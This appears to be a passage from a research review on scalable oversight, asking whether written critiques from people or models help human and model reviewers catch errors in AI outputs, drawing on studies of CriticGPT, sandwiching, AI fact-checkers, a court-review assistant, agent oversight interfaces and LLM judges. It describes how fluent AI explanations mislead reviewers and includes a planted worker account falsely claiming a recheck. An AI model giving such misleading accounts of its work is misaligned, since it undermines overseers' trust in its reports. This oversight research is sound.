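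The caption score in the table measures how closely the trained model's captions match the wording of reference captions. The last column shows how often the model preferred the corrected caption to the original draft, where guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used for training | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
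| Unhelpful | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

All three kinds of damage lowered scores, and inaccuracy lowered them most. A model trained on captions alone scored 12.0 and 50.9%, so inaccurate critiques were about as useful as none. The second check made a large difference, even though the first annotators were highly trained and well motivated. An organization planning to train models on its reviewers' written reasons should therefore have someone check those reasons.

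These figures measure how useful the critiques are as training material, not how many errors the annotators caught or whether writing a critique helped them catch more. To find that out, the researchers would have had to plant errors in captions and compare annotators who wrote critiques with annotators who only accepted or rejected each caption. The researchers report that their workflow produced more accurate captions than editing by hand. But that comparison also changes who does the writing, so the gain could come from annotators having more attention left for the video.

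The team's own annotators also rated the captions, giving the model's drafts an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the final versions 5.0. Annotators keep revising until they can find nothing wrong, so a perfect score from the same team is almost guaranteed. The score wouldn't reflect any error that everyone on the team overlooked.

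## Do written critiques from a model help people find errors?

People who read a model's written critique usually find more errors than people working alone. It is less certain that they judge better, because models also invent flaws and readers believe some of them. In this arrangement, the model articulates the critique and the person only has to read it.

### Why a critique could help a weaker judge

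Confirming a flaw often takes less skill than finding it. For example, a reviewer could easily miss that a "<" in code meant to total an order makes the loop stop before the last item. If a critique pointed this out, the reviewer could confirm it within a minute by working through a three-item order. A weak judge with a good critic might therefore catch flaws it would never have found alone.

A critique is less useful for showing that work is sound than for finding errors in it. A critique that reports no flaw doesn't prove the work is sound, because the critic may have missed one. The critic may also report a flaw that doesn't exist, and a reviewer could take longer to refute a false claim about an obscure software library than to confirm a true one.

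Much therefore depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The critic names the real flaw in 70% of flawed outputs, and the reviewer believes 80% of those critiques. The critic also reports a flaw in half of the sound outputs. If the critic's successes are independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer now catches 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 74%, of flawed outputs.

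| | No critique | Reviewer believes 20% of false critiques | Reviewer believes 60% of false critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.03 | 1.51 | 0.96 |

The catch rate rises equally in both cases, but d' improves only if the reviewer can tell true critiques from false ones. The calculated catch rate of 74% also depends on the reviewer looking for errors as hard as before. A reviewer who only judged the critic's claims would catch 56% of flawed outputs.

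### Critiques of summaries

In the first substantial test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model on human critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

Paid labelers then looked for as many faults as they could find in summaries of long passages. Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the labelers worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

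| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid critiques barely changed, which is evidence that labelers did not adopt whatever they saw. But they submitted more critiques, so the number of invalid ones must have risen, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per misleading summary. Nobody established which of the ordinary summaries were sound, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Labelers who criticized 78% of the model's summaries may have been finding more real faults or becoming pickier.

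The labelers also seem to have found fewer problems themselves. They submitted about 50% more critiques with help, but they adopted about as many from the model as unaided labelers found in total, so their own contribution fell by about half. Some of that drop is harmless, since labelers don't need to rewrite a point the model has already made. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

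An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing whether critiques improve a verdict. Labelers chose the better of two answers, and the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled judgment of five unaided labelers. Human-written critiques reliably made the choices more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The model used then was a weaker critic than people, and it could not always describe the flaws it could detect.

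### Critics trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked that the file's path began with that text, and CriticGPT wrote that this would also allow files in a similarly named folder. A reviewer who might have missed this flaw can confirm it by trying "/safedir2".

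To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and rewarded the critic for writing critiques that this model scored highly. Inserting the bugs helped because contractors who already knew about a bug could more easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

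For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

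The critic invented bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picking the one with the highest score, which combined its predicted quality with a bonus for each problem it listed. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques.

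Teams of a contractor and the critic did somewhat better than this tradeoff would predict. The contractor started with the critic's comments already filled in and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. Teams covered the serious problems about as completely as the critic alone, and far more completely than contractors alone. They invented fewer bugs than the critic but more than contractors alone. The critic therefore found most of the problems, and the contractors mainly filtered out its bad comments.

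The critic also found problems that human review had missed. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it alleged a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers and contractors may have agreed with some objections because they sounded convincing. To measure how often contractors were persuaded this way, the researchers could have shown them plausible but false critiques of sound answers.

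Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so a critic built today would find many more bugs. Later experiments have concentrated instead on whether people can tell when the critic is wrong.

### When people know what the model thinks

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had encouraged optimism about weak judges. It used *sandwiching*, a design in which the model has more knowledge than the participants but less than the experts whose answers set the standard. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot they knew was unreliable. Some questions came from professional and academic exams, and others tested comprehension of a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

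People who used the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. However, the results come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help, because the design requires participants who lack the relevant knowledge.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The stories showed no such pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. This strategy can be more accurate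 than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spots a flaw in the model's reasoning, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the person knew. The message counts are only weak evidence that participants did this, because harder questions also tend to produce longer conversations.

Their own first study asked questions participants were unlikely to know the answers to, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, giving a probability before and after talking to a language model. The model's original answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument from the model for each answer.

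Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting all its original answers would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did make people defer less to the model. On average, those who read them raised the odds they gave the model's answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, with no clear loss when it was right. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a large gain there adds little to the overall score. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance.

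Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also abandoned about 18% of its correct answers, which gives a d' of only about 0.6. This slightly overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. These methods would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong.

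In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list suggested looking up whether one word meant "cry" and another meant "scream".

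The lists of suggested questions did not help. People who had the lists scored 73%, people without them scored 74%, and the model scored 75%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful to a non-expert. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly but reliably worse than those without.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in the model's answer after 20 minutes of searching, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when they earned $15 for each correct answer and had to write a short summary of their reasoning. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes.

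That is plausible, but some questions may instead have misled people and the model alike, in which case anyone searching the web might have reached the same wrong answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answer averaged 73%, the same as those with help, although two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. A larger group like this could show whether seeing the answer first led people astray.

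### Showing evidence or showing conclusions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing human raters AI-written critiques, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's written output cause this. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a rating with a confidence score.

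The fact-checker got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, compared with 75.1% for people on their own. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident and its accuracy was 60.5%. They compared nine ways of presenting its output against giving raters no help, with about 72 raters for each.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's rating was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
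|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and rating | 86% | Reliably worse than with no help |
| Two full arguments for opposite ratings | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The full explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it had no reliable effect overall. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The opposing arguments made no difference, and raters may have ignored them.

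Evidence alone was the only format that reliably raised overall accuracy, though with nine formats in the comparison, one could have succeeded by chance. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped these raters, and showing them the full output with its rating and confidence score made them less accurate. An organization that tests a critique on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to lower accuracy.

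### Reviewing court cases with citations

The strongest evidence of better judgment comes from a court tool that shows both its conclusions and the evidence for them. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a *default judgment* for the company that sued. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assistant that indicates whether each requirement is satisfied and cites quotes or tables from the case files. The assistant extracts the quotes and checks that they appear in the files before it writes its explanation.

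They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant. Those who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The researchers also reported how often students rejected defective and valid cases, and the false alarm rates and d' below come from those figures.

| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Catch rate, without and with | False alarm rate, without and with | d', without and with |
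|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have blocked the judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% | 1.5, 2.3 |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Required an amended filing | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% | 1.6, 2.1 |

Sensitivity rose for all three kinds of defect, so the assistant did not just make students reject more often. But the gains in the catch rate are fragile. For the most serious defects, the difference between 73% and 82% comes from a single case. The website also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after 10 minutes, so some unaided students may have missed defects only because they ran out of time.

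Most of the improvement could have come from following good advice. On every requirement, the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students, and students who used it usually did only slightly better than the assistant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The cases were filings by debt buyers, not AI output, and the reviewer had the full documents to check against. A reviewer of AI research might have nothing equivalent.

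### Faster and more confident

Microsoft researchers found that a list of requirements for the work can also mislead people overseeing an AI agent that browses the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

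The second study compared ways of summarizing an agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the two formats were used on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

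For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each item to the agent's record. An item might say, for example, that the agent had assumed the most common breed of dog. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Their accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the difference in accuracy came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary one.

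When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. The green check marks may partly explain the difference. The researchers wrote the list by hand but based it on the agent's report of its work, so a requirement wrongly reported as met still got a check mark, as if someone had verified it.

Reviewers' preferences are not a reliable guide to which format works better. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a model's reasoning as text or as a diagram. Diagrams helped people trust the model appropriately on verbal problems but had the opposite effect on visual ones. People preferred text for verbal problems and diagrams for visual ones, which was the less helpful format in each case.

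### Does reading replace the reader's own reasoning?

The results above suggest that a model's critique partly replaces the reader's own search for errors. Saunders's labelers wrote fewer critiques of their own, and Jain's raters made mistakes by following explanations that they would have avoided alone. But neither experiment recorded what readers were thinking, and skipping a search that the critic has already done well is sensible. The danger is that a reviewer with a fluent critique could miss flaws it leaves out, just as Skitka's students missed more events when an automated aid failed to announce them.

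One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's view. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced overreliance on AI advice. But stating a probability may not be enough. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies did so before they saw anything from the model, and still moved toward its wrong answers. Writing out a reason first might work better, since Tao and colleagues found a gain from written reasons, but it might also make people defend a bad first impression.

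None of these studies compared reading a critique, writing one, and writing one before reading the model's. Saunders and McAleese each compared people who wrote critiques from scratch with people who started from the model's, but neither study included a group that wrote first and read afterward. In the closest experiment, by Drapeau and colleagues, reading a counterargument made online workers more accurate, but they were labeling data, not checking a model's work.

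A direct test would add a fourth group that neither reads a critique nor writes anything, and give all four groups the same amount of time with a mix of sound and flawed outputs. Some critiques would describe flaws that don't exist, and others would omit the planted error. The critiques that omit the error would be the most informative. If people who read them first missed the error more often than people who had no critique, the critique would be replacing their own search. If writing first removed that difference, an organization would have a good reason to hide the model's critique until the reviewer had written something down.

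## Do model reviewers catch more errors when they must explain their verdicts?

Small models judge better when they reason before they decide. But in the most careful experiment so far, requiring an explanation along with the verdict made models reject more correct code and catch almost no more bugs. The bugs in that experiment were easy to find, though. On harder material, checking the evidence seems to matter more than explaining the verdict.

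A model can reason before it gives a verdict, include an explanation with the verdict because it was prompted to, or explain a verdict it has already given. Many current models reason by default, so a model asked for "only a verdict" may still reason at length before giving one.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. The models picked the better of two answers and saw each pair in both orders. A judge can't raise its score on this task by rejecting more answers, so a higher score is good evidence that it can tell better answers from worse ones. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer needs.

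| Kind of question | No reasoning | With reasoning | No reasoning, but a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Hard chat | 60% | 79% | 69% |
| Safety | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| Reasoning problems | 77% | 96% | 79% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and took less than twice the computation, while showing the model seven labeled examples raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. Reasoning also made the model's choices more stable. For instance, they changed less when the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words.

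The smallest model also gained about 10 points on average, but almost none of the gain came from hard chat or safety questions, where its accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning seems to help a model use ability it already has. The two larger models did better on safety questions with the rubric than with reasoning, perhaps because those questions depend on a policy that a model can't work out for itself.

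Stronger models may need visible reasoning less. In the main experiments of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models explain each comparison before giving a verdict. When told to give the verdict alone, most models became less consistent. They more often changed their preference when the answers swapped places, or ranked answers in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On close comparisons, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

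A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but not necessarily accurate. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to make fewer errors, but they were comparing different models, so this doesn't establish that dropping the explanation made any one model less accurate.

Another of their results supports writing down criteria before judging. When a model wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, it contradicted itself on 16% fewer pairs. Without fixed criteria, models seem to judge each pair by whatever distinguishes the two answers.

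Even if reasoning improves performance on average, it may not help on a particular task. Liu and colleagues found that it made several models worse at recognizing faces and at spotting strings that broke a hidden grammar.

### Verdict first or critique first?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models were not consistently more accurate when they wrote a critique before their verdict rather than after it. Two fairly small models judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. The prompt asked for a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone. Verdict then critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings.

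Some of the advantage of putting the verdict before the critique may come from leniency. The models passed more answers in that order than when the critique came first. They correctly passed more of the answers that met a criterion but caught fewer of those that didn't, so both the false alarm rate and the catch rate fell. Both rates also fall when a reviewer raises its threshold for rejecting, and such a change can improve accuracy just because most of the answers are good. The labels treated as correct also came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so any leniency those models shared would count as accuracy.

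Critiques also agreed with the verdict more often when they were written after it, in seven of eight settings. We would expect a justification of a decision already made to agree with it, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the verdicts were better.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak model may write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. This is plausible, and it would make writing the critique first riskier for weak models than for strong ones. It wouldn't explain any difference between giving a verdict followed by a critique and giving a verdict alone, because in both cases the model gives its verdict before writing any critique. Any such difference would have to come from chance or from the prompt's request for a critique.

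### An explanation on demand

Jin and Chen reported in 2026 that asking models to explain their verdicts on code and fix any bugs made them reject many more correct programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models. Each model decided whether a short Python or Java program met a written requirement. In separate prompts, Farrag asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The models kept their usual reasoning settings throughout, so the experiment tested what requiring an explanation adds to any reasoning they already do.

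Each cell in the table gives the result for the verdict-only prompt first, then the result for the explain-and-fix prompt. The values for d' (sensitivity) and c (criterion) are rough calculations from the average rates. A lower c means the reviewer is more inclined to reject.

| Study and labels | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9%, 60.7% | 11.5%, 7.9% | 1.4, 1.1 | −0.5, −0.8 |
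| Farrag, original labels | 14.9%, 20.3% | 6.8%, 5.6% | 2.5, 2.4 | −0.2, −0.4 |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6%, 16.0% | 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.6, 3.4 | −0.5, −0.7 |
| Farrag, adjudicated labels | 3.7%, 5.9% | 1.0%, 0.8% | 4.1, 4.0 | −0.3, −0.4 |

The criterion falls in every row, and sensitivity (d') does not rise in any. The small falls in d' in the last two rows mean little, because they depend on a few dozen missed bugs. Requiring an explanation made the models more likely to report a bug, but not noticeably better at distinguishing buggy code from correct code.

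On the audited programs, false rejections rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). All six models rejected more correct programs, with increases from 2.6 to 8.3 points. Asking for an explanation without a fix accounted for 3.4 points of the rise. Stronger models from the same families seemed less affected. The increase was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

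### Some of the false rejections were right

The models had often rejected programs that were defective. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The supposedly correct program returned 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. If a reviewer noticed this bug and rejected the program, the rejection was counted as a false alarm.

Several faults in the benchmarks let such programs through. The released tests for one benchmark, MBPP, defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. MBPP also had 533 pairs of programs for only 91 tasks, and each "correct" program appeared in about six pairs, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. In addition, 28 of the "buggy" programs differed from an apparently correct one only in their indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore.

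Farrag corrected the labels in two stages, an audit and an adjudication. In the audit, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available. In the adjudication, Farrag looked for valid inputs on which the surviving programs failed, concentrating on programs that reviewers had rejected, and found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. When Farrag systematically checked the rejected programs, 39 more turned out to be defective, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

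With adjudicated labels, the rise in false rejections shrank to 2.2 points. That figure may be slightly too low, because a defective program that every reviewer accepted would probably still count as correct. The rise is 3.7 points if programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as when an integer gets too large, count as correct.

Bad labels probably inflated the original effect, but they don't explain most of the difference between the two studies. Even with the original labels and scoring, false rejections rose by only 5.4 points for Farrag's models, compared with 18.8 for Jin and Chen's. The newer models rejected far fewer correct programs to begin with, and the explain-and-fix prompt multiplied false rejections by similar factors in both studies (1.45 in the original and 1.37 in the replication).

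### What the explanation is worth

Suppose a team submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the adjudicated rates, both prompts would catch about 9.9 of the 10. The explain-and-fix prompt would reject 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the other prompt.

If the team uses only the verdicts, the prompt isn't worth using. It adds about 2 false alarms and 0.02 catches, so a missed bug would have to be about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using it.

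A developer learns much more from the explanations than from a bare verdict. In 99.5% of correct rejections, the explanation identified the planted bug, and in 93.1% the proposed fix passed the task's tests, though this figure was 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests. In one review, Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that the inputs 35 and 21 became 14 and 21, which the function would then repeat forever. Its fix moved the remainder to the other position, and the function then returned the right answer, 7. Other models judged whether the explanations were right, but they also correctly marked as wrong a set of control explanations that blamed the wrong line.

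Developers should test reviewers' fixes before using them. When reviewers tried to fix programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 29% of the fixes broke the program or did not run.

Farrag suggests, but did not test, asking reviewers for a verdict alone and requesting an explanation only after a rejection. The later request could not affect the verdict, so an organization might get the benefit without the extra false alarms.

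### Reading the worker's account

A model reviewer may also have to read the worker model's explanation of its own output. Chen and colleagues varied this explanation in their restaurant task. Some reviewers saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a four-step summary or a walkthrough of each condition. The longest version also included a claim to have rechecked one condition, and that claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The table shows averages across five reviewer models.

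| Account that came with the recommendation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Walkthrough and claimed recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

A confident account made some reviewers here more suspicious rather than more gullible. The false alarm rate was higher with the longest account than with none, rising from 58% to 96% for a Qwen model, from 53% to 75% for a MiniMax model and from 37% to 58% for a Gemma model. It rose much less for two Claude Opus models.

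Part of the problem was how the researchers displayed the evidence. In these conditions, the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the reasons for false alarms mentioned this. Naming the restaurants eliminated that reason and cut false alarms substantially. But false alarms still rose with the length of the account in the same three models, from 25% to 65% for Qwen. A detailed account contains more claims to confirm, and these models seem to have treated some unconfirmed claims as false.

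The Qwen model's average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so its confidence was not useful for spotting wrong rejections.

### When the flaws are too easy

The catch rates in these two experiments were too high to reveal much about subtle flaws. A reviewer that already catches 99% of bugs has almost no room to improve, so requiring an explanation could show harm but almost no benefit. The restaurant task also always included the evidence against the recommendation, so that experiment would not have shown whether a misleading account can hide a subtle error.

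In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could judge answers itself with how well its critiques conveyed what was wrong with them. The model's judgments were better than its critiques would suggest, and larger models did not close the gap. The model apparently knew of flaws that it could not or did not articulate, so a person who reads the critiques doesn't benefit from that knowledge.

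Newer figures suggest a much smaller gap on easy flaws. Farrag's reviewers identified the bug in 99.5% of correct rejections, and the reviewers in the restaurant task named the violated condition in 98% of their catches. These figures are not quite comparable with the older ones because they count only flaws that led to a rejection. A model that had to explain its verdict might accept flawed work if it sensed a flaw but couldn't describe it. Farrag's verdict-only prompt is a partial check on this, and the models did not catch more bugs when they didn't have to explain.

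### Naming the flaw and choosing it anyway

On harder material, the gap can reverse. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of research proposals. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a flaw added. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the words. The flaws included unfair comparisons, leaked test data and measurements that didn't match the claim.

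The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the sound proposal in both presentation orders about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that a group of models found easy. They estimate that only 86% of the items are valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

Models often named the flaw but gave it too little weight and chose the flawed proposal anyway. One model noted that a proposal leaked some information but preferred that proposal because it disclosed the leak. Another criticized a proposal for excluding failures when it saw the sound version first, but praised the same exclusion when it saw the flawed version first. Other models mistook detail for rigor or common practice for sound method.

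A good explanation from Claude Opus 4.6 did not guarantee that it would reach the same verdict when the two proposals were shown in reverse order. It was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

Three changes improved the results:

- More reasoning raised accuracy in every model the researchers tested this way, though with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest setting still matched or beat most other models at their best.
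- Telling a model that one proposal had a flaw helped, and naming the type of flaw helped more.
- Giving a model separate written reviews of both proposals, with problems sorted by severity, helped even without saying that either had been tampered with.

The last result is the best evidence here that written critiques can improve a model's verdict on subtle flaws. Since the model had to choose one of two proposals, it could not gain by becoming more suspicious of both. Sorting problems by severity also addresses the tendency to give a serious flaw too little weight. However, the researchers used only pairs that at least one of three leading models had gotten wrong, and those three included the two models tested. Some of the gain could therefore come from luck on a second attempt. The models also read the critiques as part of the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of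 writing them.

Real reviewers usually see one proposal, without a sound version to compare it with. Every model did worse when Ebadian and colleagues had it score each proposal separately. The best, Opus 5, gave the sound proposal the higher score in 69% of pairs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d' is √2 × z(0.69), or about 0.7, compared with about 4 for Farrag's code reviewers. In an experiment on material this hard, reviewers would have plenty of room to improve if explaining their verdicts helped.

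### Planted errors in whole papers

Reviewing a whole paper is harder still, because the reviewer also has to locate the error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

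The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had preregistered the study and reported all their measures. A reviewer that comments only on what is on the page can write a long critique without noticing that something is missing. Doctors who use deliberate reflection list the signs they would expect but can't find. A similar list might help model reviewers, though Litvak did not test one.

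High reasoning made little difference to the number of errors caught, but it made reviews shorter.

| Model | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |

Differences of four or five errors could easily be due to chance. If many of the extra comments were false alarms, reasoning would still have made the reviews more accurate. Litvak did not check whether comments about other problems were right, and some may have been, since the original papers had their own flaws. In general, systems that made more comments caught more errors, as McAleese and colleagues also found in critiques of code.

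Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had the AI reviewers check clean copies. The subtle errors included a typo, a flipped sign on a minor term and a small mismatch between numbers in the abstract and the body. The strongest reviewers caught 57% to 73% of these.

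Some models received a one-sentence request for a referee report. Others received 978 lines of instructions on what to examine and how.

| Share of all planted errors caught | One sentence | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 37% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 44% | 72% |
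| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 12% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11% | 51% |

With the instructions, GPT-5.5 caught more errors in machine learning papers, and its clearly false objections on clean copies fell from 12 to 9. The share of its objections that were false still rose, from 9% to 13%, because it made about half as many objections in total.

The instructions list what to check, so the gains look more like the effect of a structured review method than of a general demand for reasons. The instructions can also be shorter. With a concise version, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning.

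### Checking or writing?

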